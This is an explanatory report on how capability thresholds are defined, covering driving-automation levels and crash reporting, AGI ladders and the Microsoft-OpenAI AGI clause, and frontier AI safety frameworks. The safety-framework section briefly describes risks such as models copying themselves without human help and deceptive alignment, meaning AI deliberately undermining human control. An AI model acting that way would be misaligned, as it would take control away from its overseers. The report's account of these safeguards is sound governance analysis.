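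It is uncertain how broadly the rules apply, because they set no standard for how well a car must drive unsupervised before it is "capable" of doing so. They also still refer to J3016, which classifies systems by the maker's intent. The wording about design goals should cover a company that is plainly developing a driverless product but calls it driver assistance in the meantime. It is less clear that the word "capable" would cover a very good system whose maker sincerely wants drivers to keep watching.

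### Crash reports on both sides of the line

Federal crash reporting rules treat the same boundary differently, because they also cover Level 2 systems, though with lighter duties for companies. In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company that fails to report can face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

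The order has two categories: Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Uber's argument would also fail here, because the order's definition of an automated driving system applies with or without a safety operator and includes any prototype its maker intends to develop into one.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and five days to report those in which an airbag deployed or a vehicle needed towing, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days (Mayer Brown, 2025) and changed which crashes companies must report.

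| What happened in the crash | Level 2, before June 2025 | Level 2, since | Automated driving, before June 2025 | Automated driving, since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 1 day | 5 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| An airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the above | 5 days | No report | 5 days | 5 days |
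| Lesser property damage only | No report | No report | Monthly | Monthly, with exceptions |

The exceptions in the last row are crashes with damage of $1,000 or less in which another vehicle hit the automated one. The company must still report minor damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something else.

The change in the third row matters most for Level 2. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objected to it and argued that the department should strengthen the programme. A crash can be violent enough to disable a car without deploying an airbag or sending anyone to hospital, and NHTSA no longer automatically receives a report of such a crash if the system was Level 2. NHTSA justified the amendments as a whole by saying that minor crashes rarely lead to useful investigations, which is plausible for scraped bumpers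 but less so for crashes that disable a car.

NHTSA rejected a request to drop Level 2 from the order altogether in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), because reports on Level 2 systems had informed numerous investigations. It defended the wider duties for automated driving systems on the ground that they do all of the driving without a driver's involvement. It also said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation.

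### What the counts can show

The reports are good for finding individual crashes worth investigating, and NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. They are poor evidence of how safe any system is, because companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel.

Reporting also depends on what a company knows. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some manufacturers receive data from a crashed car almost immediately, while others learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. In a hypothetical example, maker A's customers drive 400 million miles with its system engaged and have 200 reportable crashes, all of which the cars transmit to A automatically. Maker B's customers drive 20 million miles and have 20 such crashes, but B hears about only five. B's crash rate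 is twice A's, at one per million miles against one per two million, but the published counts would be 200 for A and 5 for B, making A look 40 times worse.

The two categories are also hard to compare. Companies must report some minor crashes involving automated driving systems that they would not have to report for Level 2 systems, and operators of automated driving systems usually have better data. A fall in Level 2 reports after June 2025 would partly reflect the new wording. Some companies have also put crashes in the wrong category, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct the errors. Companies may also ask NHTSA to withhold details that would be among the most useful to outside analysts: the system version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

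### The "Level 2 loophole"

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, made the best-known criticism of this boundary. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he argued that companies were gaming regulation by promoting J3016 as a basis for safety rules, although it is explicitly not a safety standard, and by using what he called the "Level 2 loophole" to test autonomous vehicles on public roads without oversight.

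Koopman argued that a person using ordinary cruise control is driving with some help, but a person supervising a system meant to handle city streets is looking for its mistakes, which is the job of a professional test driver. He therefore proposed classifying vehicles by the driver's job instead of by level. Production systems in the style of cruise control would stay under conventional vehicle regulation. Test platforms would have to follow SAE J3018, a separate standard for safely testing automated vehicles on public roads, even if their makers called them Level 2.

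*Unsafe At Any Level*, a viewpoint article in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep up a monitoring task for long. Drivers using a Level 2 system must also judge when it is safe to use. The article notes that many US states allowed systems up to Level 2 without formal regulation, and that the system in each of five fatal Tesla crashes was Level 2.

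Improving a driving system can lead to more crashes if the driver becomes less attentive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 200 miles and an alert driver misses one mistake in 1,000. That gives one crash every 200,000 miles. Engineers then make the system a hundred times better, so it errs once every 20,000 miles. If the driver, having seen almost no errors, now misses one in five, there is a crash every 100,000 miles, twice as often as before. The better system is safer only if the driver still catches more than nine mistakes in ten. Nobody knows the real figures well enough to say where current systems fall, and they can't be worked out from the crash reports.

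In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposed a simpler remedy that fits more easily into existing laws. A feature would be "Level 2+" if it met the Level 2 definition and could also take the car from one road to another, by turning at an intersection or using a motorway ramp. J3016 expressly disallows the term, as Koopman knows. Laws would treat Level 2+ like Level 3. A regulator could apply this test by watching the car, without asking what its maker intended.

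The strongest reply is that a supervising driver, however imperfect, makes a car safer. Tesla's own list of things its system could not handle in 2020 implies that drivers were preventing crashes, a protection an unsupervised car would have lacked. Treating Level 2 as Level 3 might even lead owners to think they could look away. Requiring permits for every driver-assistance feature would also be unworkable. NHTSA says that Level 2 systems are already on millions of vehicles from most manufacturers, and a procedure based on trained test drivers and 50,000-mile trials for each product could not handle them all. It would also delay any features that do prevent crashes.

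This reply works against requiring a permit for all driver assistance, but Koopman never proposed that. His first proposal exempts cruise-control systems, and his second exempts any feature that stays on one road. The argument about numbers is much weaker against these narrower proposals, and the remaining disagreement is about how well drivers supervise. The intersection test has a different weakness, because it classifies features by what they do rather than by how dangerous they are. Koopman himself mentions fatal crashes in which cars using only lane-keeping and speed control ran under lorries, and those features would stay in the lighter category.

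NHTSA's order already takes a middle course. A Level 2 maker must report serious crashes but needs no permission to sell the car. Legislators could add other duties in the same way, such as effective driver monitoring or reporting miles driven, without moving Level 2 cars into the permit system. Less would then depend on one threshold, and makers would gain less by staying just below it.

### A government test in Britain

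The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use SAE's levels. Before a company can market a car in Great Britain as self-driving, the Secretary of State for Transport must be satisfied that the car passes a statutory self-driving test, and must authorise it. To meet the test, the company must have designed or adapted the vehicle with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.

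The first part resembles J3016, but the second adds a standard for how well the car drives, which J3016 lacks. A badly built Level 4 car is still Level 4 under SAE's scheme, but it would fail the British test. The Act also requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle later falls short, so its classification can change with the evidence.

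The test protects mainly against companies that claim too much. A maker that tells its customers to keep watching the road has no reason to seek authorisation and can keep selling its system as driver assistance, with the driver still responsible. British law would therefore not automatically have put Tesla's feature in a higher category. However, the Act makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself, which is close to what California's judge found unlawful. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

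Under British law, while an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company registered with the government is responsible instead. This protection makes a higher classification more valuable to customers, and so perhaps to the maker.

### Level 3 and liability in Germany

Germany has had a Level 3 law since 2017, when it amended its Road Traffic Act. A driver using an approved system may turn their attention away from the traffic but must stay ready to take over when the system signals them to or when it obviously can no longer handle the driving. Mercedes-Benz received approval for Drive Pilot in December 2021.

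The amendment moved part of the liability away from the driver. A German driver is presumed to be at fault in a crash but can avoid liability by proving otherwise, which is much easier if the law allowed her to look away and the car gave no warning. The vehicle's registered keeper remains liable regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance normally covers this liability, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the system was defective. For crashes caused by an automated system, the amendment also doubled the maximum compensation under this no-fault liability, to €10 million for deaths and injuries.

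Drivers can still be at fault if they ignore a warning or an obvious problem. Koopman would be stricter and not call a system Level 3 if anyone ever blames the driver for a crash while it is engaged. German law instead requires the car to record when control passes between the driver and the system, and when the system asks the driver to take over, so that a court can work out who was responsible at the time.

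## 2023 to 2026: ladders towards general AI, and a contract that depended on one

The driving levels all concern one job, which engineers can break down into parts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much harder to define. The term roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, but researchers disagree about where it begins. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both drawn up ladders of capability levels leading to AGI, and for several years a contract worth billions of dollars depended on whether OpenAI had reached it.

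### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid that classifies AI systems by performance and by generality, which is either narrow or general. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

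*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid's examples. They include Apple's Siri, rated Competent but narrow, and Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which beat champions at chess and Go and are rated Virtuoso but narrow. The chatbots of the time could write short essays and simple code competently, but a general system has to reach the required percentile on most tasks. AI systems of about 2024 ranked no higher than "Emerging AGI" under the scheme, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

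Morris and colleagues also wrote a separate scale for autonomy, which rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) compares the taxonomy to the levels of autonomous driving, but the taxonomy usefully separates performance from autonomy. An SAE level describes how much of the driving the maker intends the system to do, so two identical cars can have different levels. On Google DeepMind's grid, those cars would share a performance tier, and only their autonomy levels could differ. A Virtuoso system can still be a tool if a person makes all the decisions.

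### What a percentile leaves open

No obligations depend on these tiers, so their vagueness has done little harm. It would matter if a law used the term "Expert AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) assesses how well various definitions of AGI could settle a dispute. It gives the scheme only partial credit for its percentiles because their link to the levels needs further specification.

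A system's level depends on which tasks the testers choose and how many they count as "most". Suppose a hypothetical system reaches the 95th percentile on seven tasks out of ten, the 60th on two and the 20th on one. It is Expert if "most tasks" means more than half, Competent if it means nine in ten, and Emerging if the testers require all ten. If the testers kept the more-than-half rule but replaced two of the strong tasks with two on which the system does badly, the same system would drop from Expert to Competent, because it would reach the 95th percentile on only five of the ten tasks.

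The comparison group matters just as much. Morris and colleagues meant adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would exclude people who cannot write English. But a translation program might do better than 70 per cent of bilingual adults and only 10 per cent of professional translators, and either group could reasonably count as skilled. The choice of test matters too. A program that outscores 90 per cent of law graduates in a written exam may be much worse than they are at handling a case for six months with a client who keeps omitting information.

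Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to a different part of the grid, the yes-or-no split between narrow and general. They propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). This improves on the split because a system that can do forty kinds of work is more general than one that can do four, but someone still has to decide what counts as a separate task.

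That role would presumably fall to Google DeepMind, which wrote the scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that choosing benchmarks, certifying systems and revising the scheme all remain linked to the institution that wrote it, and that there is no set procedure for making changes to the scheme.

### OpenAI's five steps and its "research intern"

OpenAI's ladder defines its steps by role instead of percentile. The company presented it to employees in July 2024, and The Decoder summarised Bloomberg's account of the meeting. The first step is chatbots, followed by "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, "agents" that can take actions, and "innovators" that can make new inventions. At the fifth step, AI can do the work of an entire organisation. Bloomberg's source said that OpenAI considered itself close to the second step.

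These names are easier to understand than percentiles but no easier to apply. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI arrived at the fourth step or at an unlisted sixth, and where superintelligence would fit. A system might also reach the steps out of order. For example, it might contribute to an invention, which sounds like step four, while still being too unreliable to book a flight.

OpenAI later set more specific goals, with dates. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction,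 including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 goal is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

The definition of an intern sets no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may get. In OpenAI's data for the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's announcement was fair on its own terms, because the definition allows for direction and human interns need help too. But someone who took "can carry out" to mean "usually finishes alone" could conclude from the same figures that OpenAI had missed the goal. OpenAI also chose the tasks and used an AI classifier to judge which ones had succeeded.

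The answer makes no legal difference, because neither the five steps nor the two research goals commit OpenAI to any safeguard or disclosure. The company published its September figures voluntarily, and argued that it and other developers should be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. Its safety framework, by contrast, does attach duties to capability thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic likewise attaches duties to its own threshold for automated research. OpenAI's intern milestone also concerns automated research, but it is a product goal, and reaching it triggered no duties.

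### The licence that excluded AGI

One milestone of this kind did have legal consequences. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, as Fortune (2024) explained. This let OpenAI raise money from Microsoft without promising it the technology that the charter said should benefit everyone.

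The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI closely follows the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). That wording is adequate for a mission statement, but lawyers could argue for years over its meaning in a contract, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A system that did every office job but no manual work might meet one of these measures and fail another. OpenAI's announcement of the 2019 deal described AGI quite differently, as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. A machine could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs long before it met that standard.

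The incentives were the reverse of those in the driving cases. Tesla avoided a permit by staying in a lower tier, whereas OpenAI stood to gain by declaring that it had reached the higher one, because its most valuable technology would then leave Microsoft's licence. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, gained from each year without a declaration. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, and that observers saw the board's power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights. The possibility of a declaration could help OpenAI in a negotiation even if it never made one. But OpenAI also had reasons for restraint, because it depended on Microsoft's data centres and a declaration that few experts believed would probably have ended in court.

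A further agreement in 2023 reduced that leverage. Under its terms, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Information reported these terms in December 2024, and Willison (2026) quotes them in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit requirement as an addition to the capability definition, so a system would have to meet both.

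Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising in a mediocre chatbot, or build a machine that outperforms everyone and earn very little because competitors have built one too. The test makes more sense as protection for an investor, since Microsoft would keep its licence until OpenAI's technology could pay what the investors were owed. Under this test, AGI was also a long way off. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and if it then made a hypothetical $25 billion a year, its profits would reach $100 billion at the end of 2032. The phrase "ability to generate" might have allowed an earlier date, but only if both companies accepted a profit forecast.

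### An expert panel, then fixed dates

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI still decided when to make a declaration, and the panel would act only after it did. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify what evidence they would require.

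The companies also made less depend on a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. At AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore still had a reason to want an early finding. As a hypothetical example, if it had revenue of $40 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth, each year's delay would cost it $8 billion. Microsoft now had a small reason to want an early finding too, because the agreement limited the computing power it could use if it developed its own AGI with OpenAI's technology before a declaration.

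In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and Microsoft (2026) did not mention AGI in its announcement.

| | October 2025 terms | Terms since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of AGI | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No role in the announced terms |
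| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not covered in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud services that may offer OpenAI's models to developers | Microsoft's Azure only, until AGI | Any |

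The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. The companies have published only a summary, so the full text could still mention AGI, but this would probably have no effect because the licence and the payments both run to fixed dates. GeekWire, citing The Information, put the cap on payments at $38 billion.

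A date and a sum of money are much easier to enforce than a capability threshold, because neither company needs an expert to check whether they have been reached. But OpenAI wanted in 2019 to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, and the new terms no longer do that. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft can use it until 2032.

### Giving general intelligence a score

As the two companies moved away from a definition of AGI, other researchers tried to write a better one. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's test is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' standard classification of human mental abilities. It covers ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories,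 retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each area is worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, although *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's score as 58. Hearing rose from 0 to 6 points out of ten and vision from 0 to 4, while speed stayed at 3. GPT-5 scored 0 for storing long-term memories because it could not retain what it learned from one session to the next.

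In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) calls Hendrycks and colleagues' framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A model that cannot retain anything new loses only ten points, about as many as it could gain by being very fast. Reynolds doubts that such a model is generally intelligent at all. He also objects to testing each system once and treating the result as settled.

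The objection about weights applies only to partial scores. A model meets the definition of AGI only by scoring 100, which requires full marks in every area whatever the weights. The weights therefore matter only to someone who wants to set a threshold below 100. If a contract set the threshold for AGI at 90, a model with no lasting memory could qualify by being perfect at everything else.

The method of averaging matters even more. Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, a zero in any area makes the overall score zero. GPT-5 would then fall from 57 to 0 on the same test results. The arithmetic mean is better for tracking progress, while the geometric mean better reflects the idea that a general intelligence should have no serious gaps.

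It is also unclear what counts as part of the system. Reynolds notes that many models make up for their missing memory by processing very long texts or retrieving information from an external store, which he regards as faking persistence. An employer might not care how an assistant recalls last week's meeting, as long as it does. Two testers could therefore give the same product different scores if one tested the model alone and the other included the external store.

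Even a perfectly reliable score would not be much use for deciding on safeguards, because a model could score zero on memory and hearing and still know enough chemistry to help somebody make a weapon.

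## 2023 to 2025: AI companies write safety thresholds

Company safety frameworks avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind adopted the third in May 2024. Under all three, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards ready before it takes certain steps, such as releasing the model. Anthropic credits the general idea to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later put passages from the three frameworks side by side.

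### Biosafety levels for AI

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the microbes it handles. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, which might give some information about bioweapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, caused directly by a model.

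The safeguards consisted of containment measures and deployment measures. Containment measures addressed the danger of a model merely existing, since a thief who stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could remove its safety training. Anthropic needed these measures in place before training a model at the level that required them. Deployment measures addressed harm from use and had to be ready before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. ASL-3, for example, required tests in which world-class experts spent at least dozens of hours per topic trying to get dangerous help from the model and failed.

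These rules led to a promise to pause, which Anthropic described in *Responsible Capability Scaling* as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. If test results pointed to the next level and the containment measures were not ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model had already passed into the next level, the company would lock down the weights at once and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. The one exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, in which case Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially after consulting governments.

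The biosafety analogy is weakest at the top of the scale. The most dangerous microbes on the government's list already exist, and a laboratory usually knows what it is about to handle. Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, and it could find out what a model could do only by at least partly training it. It compared this to "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. Its early guess was that an ASL-4 model might be the main source of national security risk in a field such as cyberattacks, or might survive and copy itself in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Anthropic expected higher levels but did not try to define them.

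In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. It said that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. This view is reasonable, since a model can be very good at biology and mediocre at hacking. But the old promise had given Anthropic a deadline for defining the next level. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of the companies' frameworks, points out that Anthropic had not defined its ASL-4 safeguards.

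### OpenAI's four levels become two

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI planned to rate each model both without and with safeguards. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. A high or critical rating without safeguards also required tighter security.

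Safeguards could therefore move a model into a lower tier. A model that could help a beginner make a weapon might rate high on the first test and medium on the second, because it had been trained to refuse. OpenAI later called this method flawed, with good reason, because a model that refuses the company's testers may still comply with a more determined user. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), rewritten in April 2025, now bases a model's tier on what it can do. OpenAI decides separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

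OpenAI's rewritten framework has only two thresholds. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI set both thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

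OpenAI also changed some of the thresholds. In 2023 a model was critical if it enabled anyone to create a known CBRN threat. The 2025 definition has no such clause, so a model that could guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen would be High. OpenAI would have to secure the model and add safeguards before releasing it, but could continue developing it. In cybersecurity, the critical threshold became easier to reach. In 2023 a model could be critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no system could ever do. In 2025 it only had to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

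### Google DeepMind's critical levels

Google DeepMind (2024) described its first framework as exploratory and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so.

The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. In February 2025 the company added a section on deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that AI systems will deliberately undermine human control. By September 2025 it also had an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, a subject similar to the one OpenAI had removed from its framework five months earlier.

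In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels, for capabilities that could lead to "significant" harm that is not yet "severe". In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI, a research group on AI governance, welcomed the earlier trigger. But the author objected that the new CBRN threshold differed from the existing one only in saying "significant" instead of "severe", and that the company had not explained how the two differed in practice.

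### The same dangers in different words

The table compares the definitions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in late 2025. Italics mark words that leave room for judgement.

| Danger | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | CBRN-3: *significantly* help people with *basic* technical backgrounds make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons. CBRN-4: *substantially* improve the work of a *moderately resourced* state programme | High: give *meaningful* help to a *novice* in creating a known threat. Critical: enable an expert to develop a *highly dangerous* new threat, or complete the whole production cycle without people | Give *low to medium resourced* actors help that adds expected harm at *severe* scale (covers all CBRN threats) |
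| Cyberattack | No threshold. Anthropic keeps under assessment the ability to *significantly* enhance or automate *sophisticated* destructive attacks | High: remove *bottlenecks* to larger-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against *reasonably* hardened targets or the discovery and use of *relevant* flaws. Critical: find and exploit unknown flaws in *many* hardened critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Give *sufficient* help with *high impact* attacks to add expected harm at *severe* scale |
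| Automated AI research | AI R&D-4: *fully* automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. AI R&D-5: cause a *dramatic* acceleration, such as two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | High: have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a *highly performant* mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: be a *superhuman* research scientist, or produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time for *several* months | Acceleration: has been used to make AI progress *substantially* faster than in the past. Automation: *fully* automate any Google team that improves AI, at *comparable* cost |

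The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus on "non-expert uplift", the idea that a biological threshold should depend on how much a model helps non-experts. The three companies share this idea but have not agreed on how much help should cross the threshold.

"Novice" is among the clearest of the marked words because OpenAI defines it as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it could still cover both a recent biology graduate and someone who took one laboratory course years ago. Neither OpenAI's "meaningful" nor Anthropic's "significantly" has a stated minimum. Anthropic says it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold and keeps a confidential list of CBRN capabilities that would lead it to add safeguards. The list may make the company's decisions more consistent, but the public can't use it to check them. OpenAI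 puts figures on severe harm (death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), while Google DeepMind gives none.

Anthropic's policy defines CBRN-3 in two ways. The main text refers to helping people make or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, but the appendix refers to obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model that helped with production but not deployment would meet only the appendix's definition.

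OpenAI and Anthropic also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic with the resources available online in 2023. In an invented example, novices score 20 per cent on a test of laboratory knowledge with 2021 tools, 35 per cent with 2023 resources and 45 per cent with the model. The model adds 25 points by OpenAI's measure and 10 by Anthropic's. If both companies set their threshold at a gain of 20 points, the model would reach High at OpenAI but not CBRN-3 at Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that its comparison is hard to make in practice, and testers can hardly recreate the internet of an earlier year.

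Companies could also classify the same model differently under their research thresholds. A model that made every researcher much faster but could not do a junior researcher's job alone might reach OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's AI R&D-4. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development. Taken literally, this wording means a new model cannot cross the threshold until people have used it, yet the safeguards are due before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind reduces this timing problem by also asking whether a model *will* reach a threshold.

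### What crossing a threshold triggers

Each company distinguishes between protecting a model's weights from theft and limiting what people, or the model itself, can do with its abilities. The two duties can begin at different times.

| Threshold | Security for the weights | Other safeguards | When the other safeguards are due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CBRN-3 | ASL-3 | Protection against misuse | Before deployment, with different controls for staff and trusted users |
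| Anthropic AI R&D-4 | ASL-3 | A written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals | Before deployment |
| Anthropic CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 | At least ASL-4, which Anthropic had not fully defined | ASL-4 misuse protection for CBRN-4 and a written case for AI R&D-5, both provisional | Before deployment |
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | High standard | Protection against misuse | Before release |
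| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | High standard | Protection against misuse and against a misaligned model | Before release for misuse, and before large-scale internal use for misalignment |
| OpenAI High, self-improvement | High standard | None specified | Not applicable |
| OpenAI Critical, all categories | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Development stops until OpenAI has specified them |
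| Google DeepMind CBRN and cyber | Level 2 on a scale from the research institute RAND | A safety case | Before release |
| Google DeepMind research acceleration and automation | RAND level 3 for acceleration, level 4 for automation | A safety case | Before release or large-scale internal use |

Security requirements usually take effect before other requirements, because a model can be stolen before it is released. OpenAI requires security safeguards while a High model is still in development. Under the rules Anthropic adopted in March 2025, if a model needed ASL-3 security that was not yet in place, the company could use interim measures that gave equal assurance, but it would not train another model of equal or greater ability until the full standard was ready. ASL-3 security is meant to stop most criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state programme that specifically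 targets Anthropic. The company expected roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on it.

A company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, so a duty that begins only at release can come late. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that cybersecurity is the only category in which OpenAI's thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. A model that worked as a research engineer throughout the company could therefore be rated High in self-improvement and trigger only a security requirement. This seems like a gap because such a model would have many chances to affect the company's own systems, although a capable engineer might well cross the cybersecurity threshold too.

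Competitors' behaviour can also weaken a duty after a model has crossed the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models when measuring how much risk its own added, to avoid a "race to the bottom". By 2025 it reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a similar clause but must confirm the rival's conduct, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models.

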